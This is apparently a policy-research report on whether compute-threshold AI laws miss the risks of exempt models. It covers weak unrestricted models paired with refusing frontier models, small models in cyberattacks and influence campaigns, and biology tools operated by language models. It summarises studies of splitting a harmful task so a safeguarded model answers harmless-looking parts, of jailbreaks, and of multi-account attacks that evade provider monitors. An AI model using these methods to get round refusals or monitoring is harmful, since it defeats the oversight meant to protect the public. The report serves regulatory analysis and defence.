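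Even then, coordination takes a growing share of the work as agents are added. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents, from about seven for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. They tested up to nine agents, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker of two models in that test, performance peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, although token use doesn't measure success. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, far more than in either experiment, but they were copies of frontier models.

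Including a stronger model did not remove these limits. Among 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams whose members debated as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member.

### How groups of models fail

Studies of failed runs explain some of these losses. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven popular multi-agent systems and often found little gain over a single agent. About 42 percent of the failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 percent came from poor coordination between agents, such as one failing to pass on information. The rest came from poor checking of results or ending the task too early. Better prompts were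 not enough to fix these problems.

Discussion can also turn good answers into bad ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in areas including medicine, coding and finance. Many of the failures began only after the agents saw one another's answers. Groups agreed too early, or dropped a correct answer because only a minority supported it. Because the researchers selected failed runs, their counts show how discussion goes wrong but not how often it does more harm than good.

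MAKER avoids this problem because each vote comes from a call that isn't given the other votes. Mixture-of-Agents instead gives each model all the earlier answers, which lets it improve on them but also lets errors spread. Like MAKER, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) responds to the work on failures by aiming for reliability through redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents.

### Scaffolds around frontier models

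Voting works poorly when the right answer is unusual. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built for a benchmark of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but hard for AI models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

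The system uses frontier models to generate up to 29 candidate solutions, some by reasoning in text, some from images and some by writing programs. Three judges each read the reasoning behind every candidate and choose the two most convincing answers. The benchmark allows two guesses, so the system submits the two answers with the most support from the judges. In January or early February 2026 it had the highest verified score, 72.9 percent, at about $39 per puzzle. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2 percent, but a single model soon took the lead.

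The judges solved seven more of the benchmark's public puzzles than a majority vote over the same candidates would have. The extra correct solutions were already among the candidates, but most candidates differed from them. Land also found that asking models to refine their answers repeatedly made the candidates more alike and the results worse. On one puzzle, all 29 candidates were wrong, so the judges had no correct answer to choose.

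A scaffold, or harness, can make a similar difference to one model working alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from the next benchmark in the series, in which a model must explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second harness.

The difference lay in what the model could remember. In the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The second harness also preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories to fit. With its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness, more than it scored in the standard harness at the highest setting. On the combinations of game and setting that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens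 in the second, so the better result took less inference compute.

The same kind of change helped a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol went from solving at most one level of a game to solving all six when its reasoning was retained and its history compressed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. If the tripling applied to that 7.8 percent, Sol would have reached about 23 percent, still far below Astra's 62.7 percent in the standard harness. A good scaffold helped both models but probably did not make them equal.

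Sol, Astra and the models in Land's system are all frontier models. These results show that a regulator can badly underestimate a model by testing it in the wrong software, but they do not show how much the right software would help a model with a hundredth of the training compute. Such a model might keep all its notes and still fail to work out the rules of the game.

### When combination adds reliability and when it adds skill

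Voting makes a model more reliable when the right answer is already the most common one and errors are mostly independent. Under these conditions, it can extend the length of task a model can reliably complete from a few dozen steps to a million. This matters most for frontier-scale harm when a long procedure is already known and the main obstacle is carrying it out without mistakes.

With a verifier, unlike a vote, one correct attempt is enough. Land's judges also found correct answers that a vote would have discarded, though less reliably than a verifier.

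Dividing a task among specialized models lets them handle a wider range of work, as long as someone assigns the parts correctly and the parts do not depend too closely on one another. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the parts of many real tasks are too interdependent.

There is much less evidence that groups gain new skill in the stricter sense, meaning that they can take a step no member could take in any number of attempts. Mixture-of-Agents comes closest to showing this, because its merged answers beat the best available drafts, but the test scored answers by preference. To show new skill, researchers would have to find problems that each small model fails in thousands of separate attempts, then see whether the group solves them with the same total compute.

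## A weak unrestricted model combined with a strong restricted one

Someone who wants to do harm can also combine a leading commercial model, which is highly capable but trained to refuse dangerous requests, with a small open-weight model that is less capable but answers almost anything. The small model does so either because its developer gave it little safety training or because someone has since removed that training.

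In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether a weak unrestricted model and a strong restricted one could together complete harmful tasks that neither could complete alone. They call a model safe for a task if it fails at the task on its own, which is roughly how developers test models before release.

### What the pairs could do

In some of the study's experiments, a person decided in advance how to divide the task between the models, and in the rest, the weak model helped divide it. The strong model received only requests that looked harmless, so nobody had to trick it into breaking its rules.

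The strong models were the three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two models from Mistral, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The table shows selected success rates. The figure for each model alone is its best result, whether it did the task in one go or in parts.

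| Task | Pair | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| The same | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| The same | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
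| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Posts to manipulate one simulated user | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 68.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Posts to manipulate two simulated users at once | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |

The Llama 2 and image rows are the only ones in which both models nearly always fail alone. Mistral 7B and Mixtral wrote about a quarter of the flawed programs without help, so pairing them with Claude increased an existing danger. Mixtral's 6-point gain on that task was not much larger than the margin of error.

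Some of the benefit also came from splitting up the work. With one simulated user, Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3 percent of the time when it did the task in one go and 68.0 percent when it did the task in parts. Adding Claude raised the rate by only another 3.7 points, though it helped more on the harder version with two users.

### Skill and willingness

The strong and weak models failed alone for different reasons. Jones and colleagues found that Opus and Sonnet refused at least 96 percent of the requests for hacking scripts, while Mistral 7B and Mixtral refused fewer than 1 percent but mostly wrote scripts that did not work. The strong models had the skill to write the scripts, but their training made them refuse.

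The weak model needs some skill too. With Opus as the partner, Mixtral succeeded at 21.5 percent of the hacking tasks and Mistral 7B at 5.4 percent, although neither refused. Pairing Llama 2 70B with Opus instead of Haiku raised its success with flawed programs only from 39.0 to 42.7 percent, which is within the margin of error. The study concludes that the risk will grow as both kinds of model improve. Its results varied more between the weak models than between the strong ones, though refusals by the two smaller Llama models explain part of this.

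These pairs probably did not gain a skill that neither model had. Claude could presumably have written many of the flawed programs itself if its training had not made it refuse. Testing the strong model with its refusals switched off would therefore give a rough upper limit on what such a pair could do, unless the weak model had special knowledge or tools. OpenAI ran this kind of test in the case that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

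### Why separate tests are not enough

A developer who finds a dangerous skill in such a test will usually rely on refusals and filters to make the model fit for release. The next test checks whether the released model still produces harmful answers. A model that refused every harmful request would pass, but a weak unrestricted model could still use its harmless answers for a harmful task.

Jones and colleagues therefore argue that safety depends on all the models available to a user. They rejected defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output, because a spell-checker would then count as unsafe. The definition would also count a new frontier model as safe even if it let existing open-weight models do far more damage.

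A law based on training compute can miss the pair in the same way. Training a weak model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's upper threshold and about a sixteenth of California's. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would need a tenth of that. Neither weak model's developer would have to test for dangerous capabilities unless the European Commission designated the model. The strong model's developer might be subject to every frontier duty and meet them all. In California, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, even the strong model might be exempt.

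According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a frontier model outputs if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The strong model may contribute only ordinary technical material to a harmful task, so its developer could argue that the exclusion applies. The state could answer that a program written to order is not available elsewhere, and that raising the success rate from 3 to 43 percent is a material contribution to the result.

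### How far the results carry

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks were small. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming tasks, each needing only one script, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers would work. Hiring experts to check all 12,000 outputs for the flawed-program task would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. But the researchers labeled the images themselves, without knowing which models had made them. In the manipulation experiment, GPT-4 simulated the users.

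The success rates therefore measure outputs rather than harm. A flawed program does no damage until someone gets it into software that people use, and a script is only one step in a cyberattack. The study does not directly estimate how often a pair of models could complete a whole operation, let alone cause frontier-scale harm.

The researchers also made only limited attempts at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Someone with a good jailbreak might not need the weak model.

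A later paper, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that combinations matter more as refusals become harder to get around. It used 50 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly, 18.7 percent with the best jailbreak, and 50.6 percent when combined with a weak model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which refused far less, scored 77.7 percent when asked directly and 81.2 percent in the combination. On harmless questions that the strong model would answer, the combination did worse than a direct request, so the extra computing alone does not explain the gain.

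The way the questions were selected limits what this result shows about real danger. The researchers kept questions that their weak models usually got wrong and that three stronger models, all willing to answer, agreed on. Two of the three, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight models, and a user with either would have had little need for GPT-5 on these questions. The agreed answers could also be wrong, since the study relied on agreement instead of having an expert check them.

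The strong model may not have to be used at the time of misuse. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that an open-weight model trained on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 percent of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks.

### Whether the provider would notice

The strong model's provider can see the requests it receives, but not what a weak model does on the user's own computer. Brown and colleagues tested whether looking at a user's whole history improved detection. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The better of two classifiers scored 0.71 on single requests and 0.86 on a user's history. Despite this improvement, users who tried to avoid detection could still cause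 many false alarms.

Histories help less when the misuse involves several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found that a standard monitor, set to a modest rate of false alarms, caught such attacks only 20 percent of the time. A monitor that linked activity across accounts caught them 30 percent earlier and added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic. It still covered only the provider's own traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes cases in which outside tools and agents each receive part of a task and its broader purpose is not visible to any of them.

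Some real users combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding threat actors who appeared to use several. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, a later OpenAI report described influence work that continued with other tools after OpenAI's models had refused. These cases do not show that the combinations were much more dangerous. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) noted that the people OpenAI caught had mostly improved existing tactics.

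### Duties for exempt models

One response is to give the weak model's developer some duties, because the weak model produces the pair's harmful output. Once users have downloaded the model, nobody can supervise or recall their copies, so the last good opportunity to test it is before release.

Restricting the strong model's harmless answers instead would make it less useful to ordinary users, since a programmer repairing a website may need the same answer as someone planning to attack one. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that any defence that guarantees a limit on how much dangerous information users can piece together from a model's answers must reduce its usefulness in this way.

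Weak models are also becoming more capable. OpenAI says in a cybersecurity plan that malicious groups do not need the most advanced models, because capable mid-tier systems can already give them a meaningful advantage. Developers can test for this, as OpenAI did by measuring what its open-weight model GPT-OSS could do after training for harmful purposes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model remained less capable on average than OpenAI's o3, but warns that even small open models may reach the company's "High" risk level if progress continues. GPT-OSS is probably below the EU's upper threshold.

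The duty would have to address a small model's skill more than its refusals, because users can remove refusal training. It would also come too late for models already in circulation. A law covering every new 7-billion-parameter model would burden many harmless projects, and anyone with a copy of Mistral 7B could still use it.

### Assessing what a regulated model adds

The other response is to leave small models exempt and require frontier developers to test their models in combination with small ones. Weak unrestricted models are plentiful, but the capability they lack comes from a few companies, which already have staff and procedures for dangerous-capability tests. Regulators could ask these companies for one more test without supervising thousands of small developers.

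Brown and colleagues define that measurement as the success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's rate when asked directly. Applied to the flawed programs in the earlier study, it gives very different results for the same strong model:

- With Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus adds 42.7 − 2.0 = 40.7 points.
- With Mistral 7B, it adds 49.7 − 24.3 = 25.4 points.
- With Mixtral 8x7B, it adds 31.3 − 25.3 = 6.0 points.

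A regulator would therefore have to specify the partner models, and developers would have to repeat the test as new ones appeared. Jones and colleagues recommend such testing for as long as a model remains available, since each new model creates new combinations. They accept that a high score should not always prevent release, because an ability that helps an attacker may help defenders and ordinary users more.

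New York's deleted clause on testing frontier models in combination with other software was a version of this duty. For pairs like those in the study, restoring the clause looks like the better first step. It would apply to the companies that supply the scarce skill, and their test results would show regulators which small models gain most from that skill.

The measurement becomes less useful as weak models improve. If an exempt model could complete 80 percent of a set of harmful tasks alone, no partner could add more than 20 percentage points, and the regulated model would look almost harmless by this test. Regulators would also need the exempt model's score. If the duty to test applied only to frontier developers, regulators would get that score only for the small models those developers chose as partners.

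## Small models in cyberattacks and influence campaigns

Cybersecurity and online deception are the easiest areas in which to test what an exempt model can do alone, because researchers can count messages, run programs and build practice networks. Small models already do some tasks in cyberattacks and influence campaigns well, at very low cost. The best results on long attacks come from much larger models, though anyone can download some of them.

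### What a deception campaign costs to run

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, estimates how much computing a small model would need to produce output similar to that of four kinds of past campaign. The paper defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would be right at that limit.

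| Campaign | Past case | Output in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | A 2015 fraud that cost the technology company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Political bots | 13,000 accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams that imitate a relative | One spoken reply in one to two seconds |
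| Fake nude images for blackmail | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

Puri measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic popular small models needed on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri's simulation randomly varied the model size and the number and length of messages. Puri then raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra work such as researching victims. Ten V100s still had more capacity than any of the upper estimates required, and they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

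An influence campaign needs little hardware because generating posts takes little compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 30-billion-parameter model uses roughly 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. Training a model at the EU threshold takes about 17 million times as much.

The simulation assumes that the models' output can deceive people. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proven this for models under 30 billion parameters, but cites experiments that support it. In one, models with 7 billion parameters wrote political messages about as persuasive as those of many larger models. In others, people identified fake faces or voices only about 60 percent of the time.

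A campaign also needs accounts, targets and a way to collect money. In the email simulation, the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts. Computing power was probably never the main obstacle to such a fraud, so its low cost is of little use in predicting how many more frauds will occur.

### Overlap with ordinary use

Puri also estimates how much compute five ordinary workloads use and reports that each needs more than any of the harmful campaigns. By these figures, that is true only of the larger workloads. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, and training a recommendation system once takes 10^18 to 10^19. But screening a thousand-person company's email for a day takes at most 10^15 FLOP, less than the roughly 10^16 needed for even the smallest version of the bot campaign, in which a 2-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens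 each.

The two kinds of use therefore overlap in how much computing they need, which is enough to support Puri's main conclusion. A computing limit low enough to stop the bots would also stop the protein research.

That conclusion applies to limits on running models and to export controls on chips. A training threshold does not restrict the campaigns at all once someone has released a suitable model. Both language models Puri profiled, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, are below the EU's upper threshold.

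### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic restricted access to the model and publicised a few of the flaws. AISLE, a security company, then tested whether small and open-weight models could recognise two of them, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD.

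Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that each model received the flawed piece of code on its own, with some background and often a hint, and had to answer in one go without tools. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labeled the OpenBSD code secure.

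The two best models on the harder flaw both appear to be exempt from the strictest duties. GPT-OSS-120b's training compute is about half the EU threshold. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only some of them for each token, and only those count towards N in the compute formula C = 6ND. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations.

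After a reader questioned the results, AISLE gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 answers, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repair every time.

The main objection is that AISLE showed the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes an experiment in which Semgrep, another security company, gave models tools and pointed them to the right files but did not isolate the flawed code. According to a reply under the piece, even frontier models could not identify the flaws without hints. If so, Mythos differed from other frontier models of the time, as well as from small ones, in being able to find the flaws unaided.

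Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the models could do in an unaided search. He argues that good software can select the code to examine, so many cheap models can search everything. But false alarms would make such a search harder. If a program has 10,000 functions and a model wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones, someone has to sort through about 500 false alarms to find one real flaw.

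AISLE also has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model, because it offers such a system. Fort promotes that system as a match for Mythos in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. However, the company published the models' full answers and added the unfavourable results on repaired code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentions a second replication, by Vidoc Security, but it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it provides little evidence about exempt models.

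Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. AISLE's test mostly provides evidence about finding flaws. The models tested also discussed how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none had the tools to try, and none proposed the method Mythos had used to overcome the main difficulty.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

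The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a practice network to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack, "The Last Ones", starts once the intruder has access to a company's network and takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported the first completion by an open-weight model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

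| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None |

Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gives it initial access.

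Kimi K3 did worse on a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. It did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

### Small differences at each step

If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability p^32. The table compares this probability with those for shorter and longer attacks.

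| Reliability at each step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43.0% | 3.4% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 72.5% | 36.6% |

A model that is 95 percent reliable at each step scores almost as well on single-step tests as one that is 99 percent reliable, but it completes a 32-step attack little more than a quarter as often. Tests of isolated skills, such as AISLE's, can therefore make a small model look much closer to the frontier than it would be in a complete attack.

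The same formula also gives the reliability per step implied by the share of attempts a model finishes. Kimi K3 finished 1 attempt in 10, which corresponds to 93.1 percent reliability per step. Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 corresponds to 96.3 percent, and 7 in 10 to 98.9 percent. These figures are very uncertain, because a single success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

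Real steps also differ in difficulty. With a 93.1 percent success rate per step, a model that stopped at its first failure would complete 12 steps on average, but Kimi K3 reached step 17. Models probably pass many steps easily and then get stuck on a few hard ones. Voting could make the routine steps more reliable, but would not help with a step the model cannot do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If those milestones were the only real obstacles, a 95 percent chance of passing each one would give a 63 percent chance of finishing.

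### Whether the leading open-weight models are exempt

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that two leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of single skills, one of the two, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

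The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the single skills. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cybersecurity, so DeepSeek V4-Pro is probably more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and notes that it made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance.

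Both models are much larger than those Puri studied. GLM-5.2 has about 25 times Puri's limit of 30 billion parameters, and V4-Pro has 53 times. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up 744 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

Both are mixture-of-experts models, so the table estimates their training compute with C = 6ND, where N counts only the parameters used for each token. For GLM-5.2, it uses the published figures for GLM-5, which *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists at the same size.

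| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Unconfirmed | 1 × 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens |

*GLM-5* (2026) describes further training after the 28.5 trillion tokens. GLM-5.2 is probably below the EU threshold, because its later training would have to increase total compute by nearly half to reach it.

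It is unclear whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. Under the EU's rule on distillation, the compute used to train the specialists may not count, but the compute used in the final stage of V4-Pro's own training does. V4-Pro would cross the threshold if that stage added about 3 percent to its training compute.

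Kimi K3 would cross the EU threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, based on the parameter count in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That is slightly more than Kimi K2 used and half as many as V4-Pro used, so Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. All three models therefore appear to be exempt from California's frontier duties, including the one that completed the 32-step attack.

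### How close this comes to frontier-scale harm

Deception campaigns can do a great deal of damage without meeting California's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition's financial threshold is $1 billion from a single incident, about 22 times the size of the Ubiquiti fraud. Business email fraud cost $2.9 billion in 2023, according to FBI figures that Puri cites, but across many separate incidents. Political manipulation does not normally meet the definition at any volume, because it does not directly injure people or damage property.

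For cyberattacks, the strongest evidence about an exempt model is Kimi K3's single success on a practice network of about 20 computers. In the Hugging Face break-in, frontier models carried out a complete attack on a real company, but there is no comparable case with exempt models. None of these tests measured damage.

Cost would not stop someone from attacking many small networks at once. AISI estimates that an attempt using the full 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. Many small intrusions could add up to large losses, although a court might not treat them as one incident.

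A person could also take over where a model gets stuck. AISI measured models working alone, so its results may understate what a skilled attacker could do with GLM-5.2 as an assistant. But such an attack could fall outside California's definition because a person was involved.

AISI's published comparison does not include models under 30 billion parameters. Puri found that the size a model needed to average 35 percent on six general benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the same rate applied to long cyberattacks, a 30-billion-parameter model would match GLM-5.2 in about 17 months. But the benchmarks consist of short questions, so they are a weak basis for forecasting performance on long attacks. V4-Pro's results show how much the type of task matters. It kept up with Opus 4.5 on single skills but fell behind a weaker model when it had to combine them.

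## Specialised biology models operated by general-purpose models

When the language models in the cyberattack tests are exempt, it is because of their training compute. Some biology models are exempt because of both their training compute and their purpose. Researchers train these models on protein or genetic sequences and use them to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. They are valuable in medicine, but a few could also help someone make a biological weapon more dangerous.

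Using a specialised biology model takes training in biology and computing. A general-purpose language model can now supply part of that expertise, and both models can be well below every threshold that triggers frontier duties.

### Exempt by purpose and by size

SB 53's definition of a foundation model clearly excludes a model that only predicts protein shapes. A model trained on the genomes of many species is a borderline case. Its training data are broad in one sense, and biologists adapt such models to many tasks. But its output is limited to biology, so it probably fails the requirement of general output.

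This has no practical effect in California yet, because the models are also too small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The few with compute estimates used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations, so the largest of these used about a hundredth of California's threshold.

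The definition matters more in the EU, where duties for general-purpose models begin at about 10^23 operations. The Commission's usual test also requires that a model can generate language, images or video, so a model that generates only protein sequences does not meet it at any amount of compute.

A provider could still be wrong to assume that its biology model is exempt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, counts some biology models as general-purpose because users can adapt them to many scientific tasks within their field. That view does not bind the Commission. Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can use it to designate only general-purpose models, not narrow ones.

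### The threshold in executive order 14110

The United States briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biology models. President Biden's executive order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. The order also named biological threats as a focus for testing AI models (Peppin, 2025).

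The order did not explain the choice of 10^23, but the general threshold would have missed all biology models. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with 40 billion parameters, the size of the genome model Evo 2, reaches 10^23 operations after about 420 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens. The order would therefore have covered a few of the largest biology models and left out most of the rest. The formula is less reliable for models built differently from language models.

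Critics doubted that compute was the right measure for biology models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts these models' capability and risk, and warns that a compute threshold may miss the dangerous ones. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that the amount and quality of data seem to limit progress in biology more than compute does, perhaps especially for abilities relevant to misuse.

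Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because a developer who starts from an existing model may have used very little compute to specialise it. About one in five models in Epoch's database were made this way. Enforcement would also have been harder than for the leading language models, which a handful of companies build. Universities and research groups in many countries build biology models, and a US order applies to only some of these groups.

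President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York later adopted the same general threshold of 10^26 without a separate one for biology.

### How a language model operates a specialised tool

Many biology tools have no chat window. The user has to choose a suitable tool, format the data, type commands, and interpret output that may be only numbers or sequences. A language model working as an agent can do much of this. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects a tool, writes and runs the commands, and explains the result. It can also pass the result to another tool.

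Pairing a specialised biology model with a general-purpose language model is more likely to produce a new skill than most combinations of language models. The biology model can make predictions that the language model probably could not make in any number of attempts, while the language model can plan and explain, which the biology model cannot. A user without the relevant training might get little from the biology model alone.

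A threshold for single models does not cover a general-purpose model operating a biology model, and adding up their training compute would not help much. Training GLM-5 took an estimated 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Adding one of the largest biology models, at 10^24, gives 7.8 × 10^24, which is still below the EU threshold. Most biology models would add far less.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a general-purpose model operating a specialised biology model may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each model alone. It recommends testing them together.

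If the language model is a frontier model, SB 53 may still apply. If the model chose and ran the tool for someone who could not have done so alone, its developer would find it hard to argue that the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If the language model is also exempt, neither developer has frontier duties.

### Surveys of biology tools

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It identified 1,107 tools in 76 countries, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

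The index then assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. It rated their maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse, but did not name them, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were "Red" (high concern) and 15 were "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up).

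The index indicates that at least eight tools of high concern were freely available. These eight were fully open source and made up 61.5 percent of the 13 tools rated Red. That percentage is partly a result of the method, because a tool that anyone can obtain is more likely to get a high rating. The 23 percent share of Red tools also does not apply to all 1,107 tools, since the researchers selected the most advanced.

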